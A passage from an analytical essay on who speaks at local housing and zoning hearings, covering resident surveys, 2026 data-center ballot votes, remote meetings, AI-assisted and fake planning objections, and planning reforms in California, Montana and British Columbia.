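But a board that wants information, rather than a measure of what is popular, should check neighbors' claims, and it shouldn't matter whether two people or two hundred make them. The geotechnical study in Cambridge meets this standard, but dropping the fourth home because several neighbors thought four was too many does not, unless they gave a reason the board could test. The information is also one-sided, because neighbors can describe their basements but nobody at the hearing can describe what another year of searching would mean for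 the family that would have rented the apartment.

The earliest zoning laws made a similar distinction. A model law that the US Department of Commerce published for states in 1924 gave every citizen a right to speak when a town wrote or changed its zoning, because the rules affected everyone. When an owner asked for an exception for one property, the meeting had to be open, but Lemar finds nothing in the model law that let the public testify. About half the states have since dropped the distinction and require hearings where anyone can speak for both kinds of decision.

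### Whom residents want to hear from

If residents know who speaks at hearings and approve, it is harder to say that homeowners have taken over a procedure meant for everyone. In August 2022, the planning board in Milton, a wealthy suburb of Boston, was choosing a committee to carry out the town's master plan. One member said that people who propose zoning changes should have "some skin in the game", meaning property in the town, and the others agreed.

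De Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer (2023), in *Who Should Make Decisions?*, tell this story and then ask how widely people share the board's view. In 2022 they surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities. Respondents imagined a public meeting about a housing development in their own neighborhood and chose, from a list of twelve kinds of people, those who deserved priority in speaking. These are some of the answers from people who had received no extra information:

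| Possible speaker | Share who chose them |
|---|---|
| Long-time homeowner in the neighborhood | 76% |
| Long-term renter in the neighborhood | 51% |
| Manager of the development company | 45% |
| Homeowner who bought two years ago | 39% |
| Renter who moved in two years ago | 23% |
| Person who grew up there and wants to move back | 19% |
| Homeless person who would like to live there | 13% |
| Resident of a nearby city who hopes to move in | 10% |

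Length of residence seems to matter at least as much as ownership, since more people chose the long-term renter than the recent buyer. Renters, too, chose the long-time homeowner most often. The three people who would like to move in ranked lowest, although they are the most like the building's future residents.

The researchers also tested whether people would change their minds if they knew how unequal participation was. Before answering, some respondents saw a graphic showing that speakers at public meetings are more likely to be white, male and older, and to own their homes. The share who chose at least one renter rose by 2.7 percentage points, from 61%. The standard error was 1.3 points, so the true effect could be from almost nothing to about 5 points. The share who chose at least one homeowner stayed at about 87%.

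De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that most residents favor the present inequality, but they asked respondents only who should get priority to speak. Someone can want to hear from a long-time owner first without wanting the owner to prevail. The graphic also didn't show that speakers mostly oppose new housing, which might have bothered respondents more than the speakers' age or race. The respondents were volunteers from a commercial survey panel, so the results may not match those from a random sample.

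Still, the survey shows little sign that residents feel others have taken over their hearings. They might feel differently about a decision they disliked. Their approval also can't settle whether hearings are fair to people who live elsewhere, because those people, if they were surveyed at all, were answering about their own neighborhoods.

### Comparing the hearing with a vote or a random sample

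One practical way to look for capture is to ask the speakers and a wider group the same question and see which group officials follow. The comparison with the Massachusetts referendum was a rough version of this. A town could do better by surveying a random sample of residents about the actual project before the board decides. With 400 people, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

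If a sample of residents opposes the project as strongly as the speakers at the hearing do, the speakers have represented the town's opinion correctly, though they may be older and whiter than the town. A board that refuses the project is then doing what most residents want. If most of the sample favors the project and the board still sides with the speakers, it is reasonable to suspect capture.

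Disagreement between the speakers at a hearing and a sample of residents doesn't prove capture, because the speakers may know something the sample doesn't. Telling the sample what the speakers said would address this. If residents learn that the site floods and turn against the building, the hearing has served its purpose by bringing out a fact. If they hear all the opponents' arguments and still want the building, the board needs another reason to refuse it, such as a legal rule or a severe harm to a few people that a majority might dismiss.

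A vote has more authority than a survey and is harder to fake. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, since officials check that each voter is registered and count each vote once. But he says a yes-or-no vote is unsuited to settling details such as noise limits or water sources. Voters also choose whether to take part, as speakers do, although far more people vote than speak.

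Since 2011, parish councils and neighborhood groups in England have been able to write plans for where new homes should go, but a plan takes effect only if more than half of those voting in a local referendum approve it. Bradley reports that 610 plans had passed by the end of 2018, with very high support and an average turnout of 39%. The self-selected volunteers who wrote these plans won their neighbors' approval, perhaps because they knew from the start that the plans would face a vote. But voters couldn't refuse growth, because a neighborhood plan can't provide for less development than the local authority's plan requires.

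### The data center votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run online services and AI systems (CNBC count, quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) put the overall vote against data centers at 77% and linked it to anger over utility bills and pollution.

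The measures differed widely in strictness. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% approved a milder rule that requires a public vote on large projects. An earlier and still milder measure in Port Washington, Wisconsin, requires voters' approval for certain tax districts that cost more than $10 million, and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) records that it passed with 66%.

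Opponents of data centers pass the test above. In any of these 40 places, a developer who told the council that the objectors at its meetings were an unrepresentative few would have been wrong about what the voters wanted. This also affects how we should read refusals elsewhere. In July, county commissioners in Palm Beach, Florida, rejected a data center five to one after a meeting of more than 12 hours. After November, it seems more likely that the crowd spoke for many people who had gone home than that officials gave in to whoever could stay the longest.

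The places that voted weren't a random selection, so the result doesn't show that 40 in 41 American towns oppose data centers. Sanchez cites a September count in which 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, and people collect signatures where they are already angry. The test is also incomplete without a record of what speakers said at hearings in the same towns.

Opponents of housing would not necessarily do as well. Higher utility bills affect every household in a town, but an apartment building mostly bothers the people who live near it, so a crowd at a housing hearing is less likely to speak for the rest of the town.

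### People who cannot vote

Comparing a hearing with a town vote can show that part of the town has captured the hearing, but not that the whole town is acting against outsiders. If most residents of a wealthy suburb want to keep apartments out, the hearing and the vote will have the same result, and the comparison will reveal no problem, although the people who wanted to live there had no part in either.

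The data center votes have the same limit. Only Trenton residents could vote there, not the people elsewhere who use online services or the residents of whatever place the company tries next. Mahoney writes that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, so one town's refusal may move the pollution to people with less power to refuse it. But dirty air crosses town lines, so some outsiders were probably glad of the refusal.

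Majority support also isn't enough to make a decision legitimate. Planetizen's *How Democratic Is Zoning?* asks why local control should stop at housing if it is so valuable. Without a constitution to prevent it, a city could zone whole neighborhoods for a single religion.

A partial solution is to draw the random sample from the whole housing market, so that it includes people who work in the town but can't afford to live there. Statewide votes also include people from outside the town. But most people in a wide sample have little at stake in any one project, and they can easily approve a burden that will fall on somebody else's street.

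## Does making it easier to take part change who is heard?

If the people at a hearing are unlike the people a decision affects, an obvious remedy is to make it easier to take part. A renter with two small children may not have an evening to spend at the town hall but could speak for three minutes from home. Online meetings now let people speak without travelling, and AI systems can do much of the work of writing a comment.

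People have reason to take part when B + D > C, and both changes reduce C, the cost. Who joins depends on how much the cost falls. In the invented example of the 100-unit building, attending cost $100 and only the 40 neighbors came. If an online meeting cuts the cost to $20, households three streets away, which have an expected benefit of $50, also have reason to speak, and they too oppose the building. The renters and the people searching for a home have an expected benefit of only $1.50, so they still stay away.

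An online meeting may also help parents more than retirees, bringing in neighbors with young children who used to miss hearings. Participants would then be younger, but they would still live next to the site, so their opinions about the housing might not differ. Studies therefore need to test for changes in age and opinion separately.

### Housing hearings on Zoom

In the spring of 2020, planning and zoning boards around Boston began meeting online. About 70% of the towns used Zoom, nearly half let people phone in, and only 6% required people to register first. The *Boston Globe* argued in 2021 that remote access had broadened the pool of participants and should therefore be kept permanently.

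Einstein and colleagues checked this in the same 97 cities and towns where they had studied in-person hearings. They collected the minutes that 87 of these places had posted for March to September 2020, and matched speakers to voters in 76 of them. The 798 matched speakers made 1,078 comments on proposals for more than one home.

At online hearings, the share of speakers over 50 was 22 percentage points higher than the share of voters over 50. Homeowners and white people were also overrepresented, by about as much as at in-person hearings. Opinions hardly changed, with 13% of online comments supporting the project and 61% opposing it, compared with 14.6% and 63% before the pandemic. In 14 of the 36 towns for which the researchers plotted results, no comments were supportive. However, Republicans became less likely to speak than Democrats or independents with similar traits.

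The pandemic was a poor time to test whether online meetings change who takes part. It hit renters, poorer people, and Black and Hispanic residents hardest, which may have left them less time for zoning meetings. That year's protests over racial injustice could have had the opposite effect by drawing some of the same people into local politics. Many of the projects were already under way when the meetings moved online, so their opponents may have organized beforehand. Every town moved online at once, so none were still meeting in person for comparison.

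Still, if babysitters and car journeys had been the main obstacle, removing them should have made some visible difference. Online meetings could still last three hours, and Einstein and colleagues suggest that shorter meetings might do more to broaden participation. Moving online also didn't change who got a letter about the hearing, since Massachusetts towns send those to property owners. Older residents remained as prominent as before, though they were the one group people might have expected to lose out, because of discomfort with the technology.

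### When California cities ended remote comment

California provides a better test because its cities ended remote comment at different times. Martin and Venugopal found that 96 of their 115 cities let the public speak live by video or phone at some point during the pandemic. Between January 2021 and late 2024, 61 of the 96 stopped, after about two and a half years on average. City clerks often gave mundane reasons, such as an expired software contract, a city attorney's new reading of the emergency rules, or intruders disrupting a meeting. Population, income, race and similar traits explained only 3% of the variation in how long cities kept remote access.

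The timing was therefore close to accidental, so the researchers could compare cities that had ended remote comment with cities that had not yet. Ending it reduced the number of public speakers by an estimated 1.8 per meeting. Meetings had averaged about 16 speakers before the pandemic. The estimated drop could easily be chance (p = .33), and the plausible range runs from a loss of 5.5 speakers to a gain of 1.8. Adjusting for the subjects on the agenda made the estimated loss 2.4 speakers, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

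The mix of speakers did not clearly change either, whether by age, sex, party, race or how many had spoken before. But these estimates are too rough to show that the mix stayed the same. Women's share of speakers could have fallen by as much as 6 points or risen by as much as 10, while the gap between speakers and voters is only 5 points. The estimate for race looks far more precise, but the pre-pandemic average reported with it is 35% white, while white people make up 62% of speakers in the full study. It may measure something else, so I would put little weight on it. The main estimates also leave out homeownership.

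The overall result for age may combine two opposite effects. Martin and Venugopal divided the cities by whether their speakers had averaged more or less than 53 years old before remote comment ended. After it ended, the average age fell by 3.6 years in the cities with older speakers and rose by 5.9 years in the cities with younger speakers, though the second estimate is less certain (p = .06). The researchers suggest that in the cities with older speakers, remote access may have helped residents who were older still and had trouble leaving home, while in the other cities it may have helped people with jobs and children. If so, each group dropped out when remote access ended, and the two changes canceled out in the overall average.

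This is plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern. A city whose speakers happened to be unusually old in one period will tend to have younger ones in the next, regardless of its Zoom policy, and a city with unusually young speakers will tend to have older ones. Both groups had the same comparison cities, so the comparison wouldn't fully remove this drift.

They also split the cities in half by racial makeup. In the whiter half, ending remote access reduced the number of speakers by about 5.7 per meeting (p = .09), while in the other half the number barely changed. If that result holds up, remote access had mostly added speakers in the whiter cities.

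The age gap narrowed during the pandemic. Beforehand, a typical meeting had three or four matched speakers over 65 and about two under 40. By mid-2020, the number of younger speakers had returned to its usual level, but the number of older speakers settled at about 2.5. The gap narrowed mainly because older people stayed away, perhaps for fear of infection, not because remote access brought in more young people than before.

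Busier meetings do not seem to be more representative either. In cities where a larger share of voters speak at meetings, the age gap between speakers and other voters is wider, the racial gap is about the same, and only the gender gap is smaller.

### What a language model makes easier

Besides getting to a meeting, people have to find out about a proposal, understand it and work out what to say. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can help with the last two.

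The most direct evidence comes from federal rulemaking, in which US agencies publish a proposed rule and invite anyone to comment in writing. Organizations with money and expertise have long dominated the process. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, asked people to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model's help and some without. At every level of education, people who had help found the writing easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher. But people who had help did not report understanding the proposal any better.

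Arsenault and Kreps hope the model's help will matter most to less-educated people, whose comments might now be good enough for officials to take seriously. That could happen if officials judge each comment against a fixed standard. It is less likely if they compare comments with one another, because the model did not help less-educated writers more than anyone else. Education remained the best predictor of who understood the policy.

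Another limitation is that everyone in the experiment wrote a comment because the researchers asked them to. The experiment shows that AI helps people comment well, but not that it changes who decides to comment, which is where the real inequality lies.

AI can also make it easier to find out what other residents have told officials. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) built VoicesView, a tool that searches recordings of council meetings, picks out public comments on a subject and summarizes them with links to the originals. Seventy-two residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle answered a survey, used the tool for a median of seven minutes and took nearly the same survey again at least two days later.

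The share who knew their city's rule on what the public may talk about rose from 53% to 74%. The share who agreed that commenters speak up for issues they care about rose from 49% to 62%, and the share who felt that local government hears their voice rose from 28% to 46%. The share who believed that commenters can influence the council stayed at about half.

These numbers are encouraging for trust in local government, but the study had no comparison group, and answering the same questions twice can change people's answers. The 72 participants were also much like the people who already speak at meetings. Most were white (78%), most had a degree (72%), and nearly two thirds had lived in their city for more than ten years. The oddest result is that participants felt more heard, even though they had said nothing to the council and it had done nothing for them. Yan and colleagues think people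 may feel better represented when they see others raise their concerns. A city could therefore make residents feel more heard without hearing from anyone new.

### Objections for £45

In Britain, residents usually object to a building by writing to the local council, and companies have started to sell these objections. *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, describes Objector AI, a website that offers to analyze a planning application instantly and rank possible objections by likely impact. If it finds valid grounds, the customer can pay £45 for a "toolkit" of letters, reports, speeches and a video. The company says it runs two AI systems and compares their results to limit errors.

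The traffic study that a man in Foxborough commissioned probably cost thousands of dollars. A letter from a chatbot can't replace a traffic count, but it can look almost as professional. Neighbors who could never have hired a consultant can now submit something that reads like a consultant's work, which narrows the gap between richer and poorer objectors.

The £45 service does much less for people who would benefit from a building. A neighbor who stands to lose $5,000 may well think the fee is worth paying. But the renter in the example, who would save $30 if the building went up, would lose money by paying for a letter of support, even if it were certain to work.

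Chatbots can draft a letter for free, and the two minutes it takes might be worth less than $1.50 to a renter. In principle that should bring in thousands of supporters, but a renter would still have to know about the building and believe that it would lower rents, which most people in surveys don't. Future residents would have to guess which of many proposals might become their home. An AI agent that monitored planning notices and commented on its owner's behalf could remove some of that work, but a tool that only writes letters can't. Help with writing is therefore most useful to people who already know that a project affects them, and for most housing proposals those people are the neighbors.

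Testing this prediction requires a count of AI-written comments for and against housing. So far, councils have mainly reported an increase in the total. According to the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, English councils are receiving growing numbers of AI-generated comments on planning applications and local plans, some far too long and some citing policies or court cases that don't exist.

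The Planning Advisory Service, which advises English councils, has addressed guidelines to AI systems themselves. It asks them to avoid repetition, cite only real policies, discourage bad-faith objections and add a footer saying that AI assisted with the response. AI companies don't have to comply. Iain Gilbey, a planning specialist at Pinsent Masons, would instead have councils accept only comments whose authors declare whether AI helped write them. It's hard to see how a council would catch people who lied.

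### Invented neighbors and invented supporters

Tools that make it easy to write objections also make it easy to invent people to sign them. Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* that the chief executive of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to create planning objections to the London nightclub Heaven from nonexistent neighbors. He received a 12-month conditional discharge and had to pay £85 and a £26 victim surcharge, which is a weak deterrent to anyone with a commercial interest in a site.

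A dispute in Cardiff suggests that supporters can use the same trick. More than 3,000 people objected to a data center on the site of a park-and-ride lot, which campaigners say is a record for Wales. The council listed two comments in favor, one of which seems to have been a filing mistake. Then an account named Tomos Owen began praising the scheme in a local Facebook group. *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre's only supporter* (Gogarty, 2026) found that the account was days old and that most of its friends looked like bots. Group members ran its profile picture through a detector, which flagged it as AI-generated.

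The developer's public relations firm said the account had nothing to do with them, and nobody has shown who ran it. It posted only on Facebook, so the council had no fake comment to consider. This is weak evidence of what AI can do for developers. But a developer has more at stake than any single neighbor, so there's no reason to expect only opponents to invent people.

The closest U.S. case to a housing hearing involves a regional agency, the Bay Area Air District in California. It received at least 85 comments opposing its plan to phase out gas water heaters, all sent by an AI software company. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *San Francisco Chronicle*, says that ten of the people named on the letters told the newspaper they had never authorized them. It is uncertain whether the people named on the rest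 had done so.

Fraud of this kind doesn't require AI. Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favor of a federal retirement savings rule and found sham submissions, some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). Officials in several American communities have also received many seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). Neither account says that AI wrote the comments. People could do this years ago with a list of names and a form letter, and AI mainly makes the fakes harder to spot by letting them make each letter different.

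Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on the federal government's comment website, regulations.gov, without writing extra comments. The form had a field for the number of people a submission represented, and the site added whatever number the sender typed, up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the field.

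### What volume does to the people who read

A flood of comments distorts decisions most where officials count them as a measure of opinion, which favors whoever can generate the most. The formal rules mostly put substance ahead of numbers. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in the federal government, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law on rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they get, and that a high total can hide the few comments with substance. English planning officers likewise give a point the same consideration whether one person makes it or dozens do, according to the essay *How AI is slowing down the planning system*. In Cardiff, the council's planning officers recommended approval despite the 3,000 objections.

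Elected officials are freer to go by the number of letters, and many may want to. But a council that knows some of its letters are fake can learn less from the total. It may start to discount all of them, including those from the 3,000 people in Cardiff, none of whom has been shown to be fake. Someone could deliberately weaken genuine opposition by adding obvious fakes.

Officials have to read the letters even if they ignore how many there are. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* report, an organization of local government lawyers told the newspaper that most complaints to British councils were now ten times their former length and that the longest was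 about 200 pages. Some of the complaints are about planning applications. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* adds that the staff have no extra budget for this work.

So far, the length of submissions seems to be a bigger part of the problem than their number. London's transport authority received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, but that was only 5% above its previous peak. A letter that takes two minutes to generate can take an official an afternoon to check, particularly if it cites court cases that may not exist, and the checking also delays decisions.

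One response to AI-generated objections is to use AI to read them. The planning service for Cambridge, England, and the surrounding district tested a University of Liverpool tool on three consultations. Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes* reports that the tool did in 16 minutes what would take a team of officers more than three days. The British government has supported a similar pilot for local plans, described in MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). English councils are also due to try a Google tool for processing applications, which the *Financial Times* presented as an answer to AI-generated objections, according to RICS, the professional body for surveyors.

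A summary of public comments is good at reporting that 400 people mentioned traffic, but may be worse at keeping the one letter from a resident who knows that the houses on the street are sinking. US federal agencies increasingly use language models to process comments, and *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) raises the related question of whether the models treat every commenter alike.

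The other response is to make commenting harder again. Some British bodies have set word limits or fixed forms for complaints. In Ireland, the office that hears appeals over access to environmental information stopped taking them by email in April 2026 and now accepts them only through its web form or by post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages in which staff hoped the form's word limit would reduce long AI-written appeals. One official admitted they hadn't yet seen many, and another worried about people who would struggle with the form.

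Each appeal to the Irish office also costs €50, which should deter anyone from sending thousands. A similar fee at a housing hearing would stop people from sending machine-written letters in bulk, but it would bring back the original imbalance, since most neighbors would pay it and most renters wouldn't.

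## What happens when project hearings are replaced?

Online meetings and help with writing leave the hearing as it was, but several governments have changed who decides on new housing or when the public can object. California lets many buildings go ahead without a hearing if they meet written rules. Montana and British Columbia have tried to move public comment to the stage when a city writes its plan. Texas has made it harder for a few landowners to obstruct a rezoning, and New York City has taken some final decisions away from its council. Toronto chose residents by lottery to advise its planners.

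A reform can get more homes approved without getting more built, because developers with permits may still lack the money to build. Even if more homes are built, the same people may be heard as before.

### California's by-right law

California gives every city a target for the number of homes it should permit at each income level. SB 35, a state law passed in 2017, takes away a city's discretion over certain projects if the city falls behind. *Streamlining Multifamily Housing Production in California* (Manji and Finnigan, 2023) describes which projects qualify. A project must have at least two homes, meet the city's written zoning and design standards, and reserve 10% or 50% of its homes for people on lower incomes, depending on which target the city has missed. It can't replace homes that anyone has rented in the last ten years.

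SB 35 has made approval faster where developers have used it. *How Can Procedural Reform Support Fair Share Housing Production?* (O'Neill and Wang, 2023) compares 18 developments that Los Angeles approved under the law with 11 similar ones from the four years before it. The median approval time fell from about seven months to less than three. Opponents had appealed two of the 11 earlier projects. Approvals also got faster in San Francisco, but O'Neill and Wang found only one earlier building there that was similar enough to compare. Their data cover only approved projects, so the data can't show whether the law led developers to propose more housing.

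Between 2018 and 2021, developers used SB 35 to propose more than 18,000 homes in 156 projects. The count includes projects that cities had approved or were still considering, although the Los Angeles Times' *A California housing law led to thousands of new homes, report says* (2023) described them all as new homes. Most of the projects were entirely affordable housing, which usually depends on public money. Some projects would presumably have gone ahead later under the old rules.

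SB 35 has also done less than one might expect where opponents are strongest. Manji and Finnigan interviewed planners, developers and lawyers, and concluded that developers mostly used the law where local officials already wanted the housing. Those officials could then tell angry residents that the state had left them no choice. Where officials were hostile, developers often avoided the law because they needed the city's goodwill or its funding for later projects. Of the 28 cities and counties that O'Neill and Wang considered, 23 at first reported no approvals under SB 35.

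Some developers used SB 35 when they met resistance. In Sebastopol, a developer of farmworker housing spent three years on the city's ordinary process before switching to SB 35 in 2022. By-right approval can still depend on enforcement. In Burbank, the city council named itself the design review board and turned down a townhouse project. The developer sued, the state sent the city a notice of violation, and the city approved a modified version after a settlement.

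### Approvals and homes in San Francisco

San Francisco is a harder test because opponents there had unusually strong rights. SB 35 at first made little difference to ordinary apartment buildings in the city. The city had met its target for market-rate homes, so the law covered only projects in which at least half the homes were affordable (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023).

A second law, the California Legislature's *SB 423* (2023), changed this by making San Francisco report its progress two years earlier than other cities. By then, the city had fallen behind on market-rate homes too. According to the San Francisco Planning Department's *Streamlined Multifamily Housing Approval (SB 423)*, code-complying buildings with two or more homes have qualified for by-right approval since June 28, 2024. Those with ten or more must include some affordable homes. Neighbors get no notice of these projects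 and no hearing on whether to approve them, although in some neighborhoods the developer must attend an informational hearing before applying.

The San Francisco Planning Department's *2025 San Francisco Housing Inventory* (2026) tracks homes from application to completion:

| Year | Homes in applications | Homes approved by planners | Homes authorized for construction | Net homes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
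| 2021 | 8,041 | 3,796 | 1,835 | 4,621 |
| 2022 | 2,602 | 2,893 | 2,898 | 2,781 |
| 2023 | 2,674 | 3,045 | 2,997 | 2,544 |
| 2024 | 2,517 | 5,739 | 1,031 | 1,603 |
| 2025 | 9,614 | 3,723 | 1,900 | 2,669 |

In 2025, the first full year under SB 423, the number of homes in applications nearly quadrupled. The number of projects rose only from 241 to 289, so most of the increase came from bigger buildings (the average went from about 10 homes to 33). This is consistent with developers no longer fearing that a large building would provoke a fight, but something other than the hearing must also affect these numbers, because developers applied to build almost as many homes in 2021, under the old rules.

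Construction has not followed. Most homes completed in 2025 were in projects that began well before SB 423, and the city finished only 405 homes in the first half of 2026, according to *Only 405 Homes Built in First Half of 2026* (2026) by GrowSF, a local advocacy group. The San Francisco Planning Department's *2026 Q2 Housing Development Pipeline* (2026) shows that the city's official list of proposed housing had by then grown to 75,853 homes. GrowSF notes that half the homes in a slightly earlier total were in huge developments that builders will complete in phases over many years, and that only 3,301 homes had reached construction.

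The main obstacle now seems to be money. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Evaluation of Financial Incentives for Housing* (2026) found that construction costs rose by 53.5% between January 2019 and December 2025, while rents had barely returned to their earlier level and condominium prices were flat. City studies estimated that a typical new home costs $80,000 to $308,000 more to build than a developer could afford to spend. The analyst was evaluating the city's cuts to developers' fees, which had failed to revive building, but faster approval faces the same problem. By August 2025, more than 20,000 approved apartments remained unbuilt, according to The Real Deal's *Tariffs, rising costs delay construction of 20K units in San Francisco* (2025).

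The analyst also followed 113 projects that had stalled by late 2023. Two years later, the city had dropped 65 from its list for inactivity, and only five had started construction. Developers were filing more applications while fewer collected their building permits, perhaps because they expected rents to rise eventually but not soon.

After planners approve a building, inspectors must also approve its construction drawings. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Post-Entitlement Permitting in San Francisco* (2026) found that this took a median of 114 days for housing permits that developers both filed and received between January 2024 and August 2025. The typical wait is probably longer, because that figure leaves out applications still waiting at the end of the period. SB 423 removed the planning hearing, but the drawings still go through a median of three rounds of review.

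So far, the rise in applications is the only result that fits the reformers' hopes. This doesn't show that by-right approval fails to produce homes, because SB 423 took effect in San Francisco during a building slump. The law may matter much more if rents recover while thousands of homes are approved but unbuilt.

The state is likely to demand more anyway. According to The Frisc, San Francisco's housing plan has a backup clause that takes effect if the city fails to permit 29,049 new homes in time. The city is unlikely to meet the January 31, 2027 deadline, according to Gilman (2026), in *State set to force S.F. to pass ‘drastic measures’ to boost housing*.

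### What tenants lose

While London Breed was mayor, San Francisco's Planning Commission voted 4–3 to let the planning director approve projects that use a state program allowing extra density. Almost every developer of market-rate apartments was expected to use that program. The three commissioners appointed by the elected supervisors all voted no.

48 Hills' *Planning Commission agrees to end public input on many housing developments* gives the tenants' case against the change. State law bars approval without a hearing if a developer has forced out the tenants, but according to activists at the meeting, the city had no rental registry and no way to check. Theresa Flandrich, a tenant organizer in North Beach, said she had brought the commission evidence that people had been living in buildings whose owners were trying to get around the rules. Without a hearing, a landlord could buy out the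 tenants and apply to demolish the building without mentioning them.

This objection is stronger than the general complaint that tenants lose bargaining power. Flandrich supplied a fact that decided whether the project qualified under the law, and hearings are good at bringing out that kind of information. But a city can find out who used to live on a site without debating whether the new building is welcome. It could keep a register of rented homes, or notify neighbors and tenants' groups and accept evidence on that one question. If it does neither, the protection for tenants depends on the permit applicant's honesty.

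Tenants can also win protection when the rules are written. In 2025, San Francisco's supervisors added protections for rent-controlled housing to a plan for taller buildings in the north and west of the city, according to the California Planning and Development Report's *CP&DR News Briefs November 4, 2025* (2025). A rule like this covers every site, including those where no organizer knows the tenants.

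### A hearing that can no longer refuse

A state can also legalize apartments but keep the hearing. In Warner, New Hampshire, a nonprofit developer wanted to build affordable apartments near a highway exit, beside a supermarket and a McDonald's. The Concord Monitor (2026) reports that the developer redesigned the top floor because people disliked the roof, and cut the building from 48 homes to 34. The zoning board still rejected the project 3–2 in June 2025, finding that it would harm the character of the district.

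The developer sued, and in March 2026 a judge ruled that the board had too little evidence for its claims. In July a new state law let developers build apartments in commercial districts without special permission. When the project came back before the town that month, neighbors could still attend and object, but planning board members seemed resigned to the project. They talked about schools, the river and the cost of policing.

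Those are reasonable subjects for a hearing, and discussing them may improve the building. But the new law came too late to save the 14 homes the developer had already given up. It also angered people who had expected their objections to count. Janet Garcia, who had lived in Warner for 40 years, said the state was trying to "shove it down our throat". Some of Warner's residents would probably agree with Arnstein that such a hearing is tokenism.

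### Montana moves the debate to the plan

Many reformers would rather move public consultation earlier than simply reduce it. In *Thought Zoom Would Save Local Democracy?*, a commentary for the conservative think tank Manhattan Institute, Hendrix proposes collecting public input on a citywide plan that clearly states what people can build. Officials would then not need to hold a hearing on each project.

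Montana's legislature wrote this idea into law in 2023. The Montana Land Use Planning Act covers cities of at least 5,000 people in counties of at least 70,000. The Montana Supreme Court's *Montanans Against Irresponsible Densification, LLC v. State of Montana* (2026) describes how the act works. Each city must write a land use plan and review it every five years. In the process, it must publish drafts, hold public meetings, and take and respond to written and spoken comments. It must consult the public again when it writes or changes its zoning to match the plan.

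When a developer later proposes a building, a city planning official decides whether it substantially complies with the plan and the zoning, and whether the city considered the building's likely effects when writing them. If both are true, the official can approve the building without inviting comment. If the building would have new or significantly greater effects, the public gets 15 business days to comment, but only on those effects.

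This differs from by-right approval because "substantially" leaves room for judgment, and the official can approve some projects that depart from the rules. The 2023 act therefore removed most of the public's role in individual projects but left the official some discretion. Neighbors could appeal to the planning commission and then to the city council, each of which would consider the case afresh. But the act set a 15-business-day limit for the first appeal and didn't require the city to publish the decision unless the project divided up land, so a neighbor might not learn of the approval until digging started.

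A group of homeowners from single-family neighborhoods in seven cities sued in December 2023. They argued that the act took away the public's right, under Montana's constitution, to a reasonable opportunity to participate before government agencies make final decisions. Their group, Montanans Against Irresponsible Densification (2024), pointed out that the state had required hearings on new subdivisions for fifty years. In March 2025 a judge in Bozeman agreed that the limits on participation were unconstitutional, according to the Daily Inter Lake (2026).

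The state supreme court unanimously reversed that ruling on March 17, 2026. The constitution guarantees a reasonable opportunity to participate "as may be provided by law", and the court held that this wording lets the legislature decide at which stage people participate. Residents could speak when the city wrote its plan, when a project had effects nobody had considered, and on appeal. The court decided only whether the act was invalid in every possible case, so a resident who received too little notice of a particular plan or project can still sue.

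The homeowners lost in court, but the legislature had already given them part of what they wanted. Amendments passed in 2025 require cities to give notice of an official's initial decision on a project and then take comments for 15 days. Those provisions expire on June 30, 2027, when the stricter 2023 limits will return unless the legislature acts. Cities also had until May 2026 to adopt their own participation rules. Montana has therefore not yet tried the system its legislature designed, so we don't know whether it would produce more homes.

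### British Columbia drops the hearing but keeps the vote

British Columbia's legislature passed a similar reform, Bill 44, in late 2023. It bars cities from holding a public hearing on a rezoning if the project is at least half residential and fits the city's official community plan. Cities must update those plans every five years and hold a public hearing when they do.

In British Columbia, elected councils still have to vote on each rezoning, whereas Montana leaves decisions to a planning official. Residents can write to councilors before the vote, and the council can still refuse a project. The province has therefore come closer than most places to the missing experiment of ending hearings without changing anything else. But the same law also made most cities allow three to six homes on lots that had been limited to a single house or duplex, which could explain any change in building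 since then.

### Who takes part in a plan?

If neighbors dominate project hearings because they have the most at stake, a citywide plan should attract a more balanced crowd. Suppose a plan allows fifty buildings like the invented 100-unit one. Each renter now stands to save $1,500 instead of $30, so with the same 5% chance of changing the outcome, commenting is worth $75.

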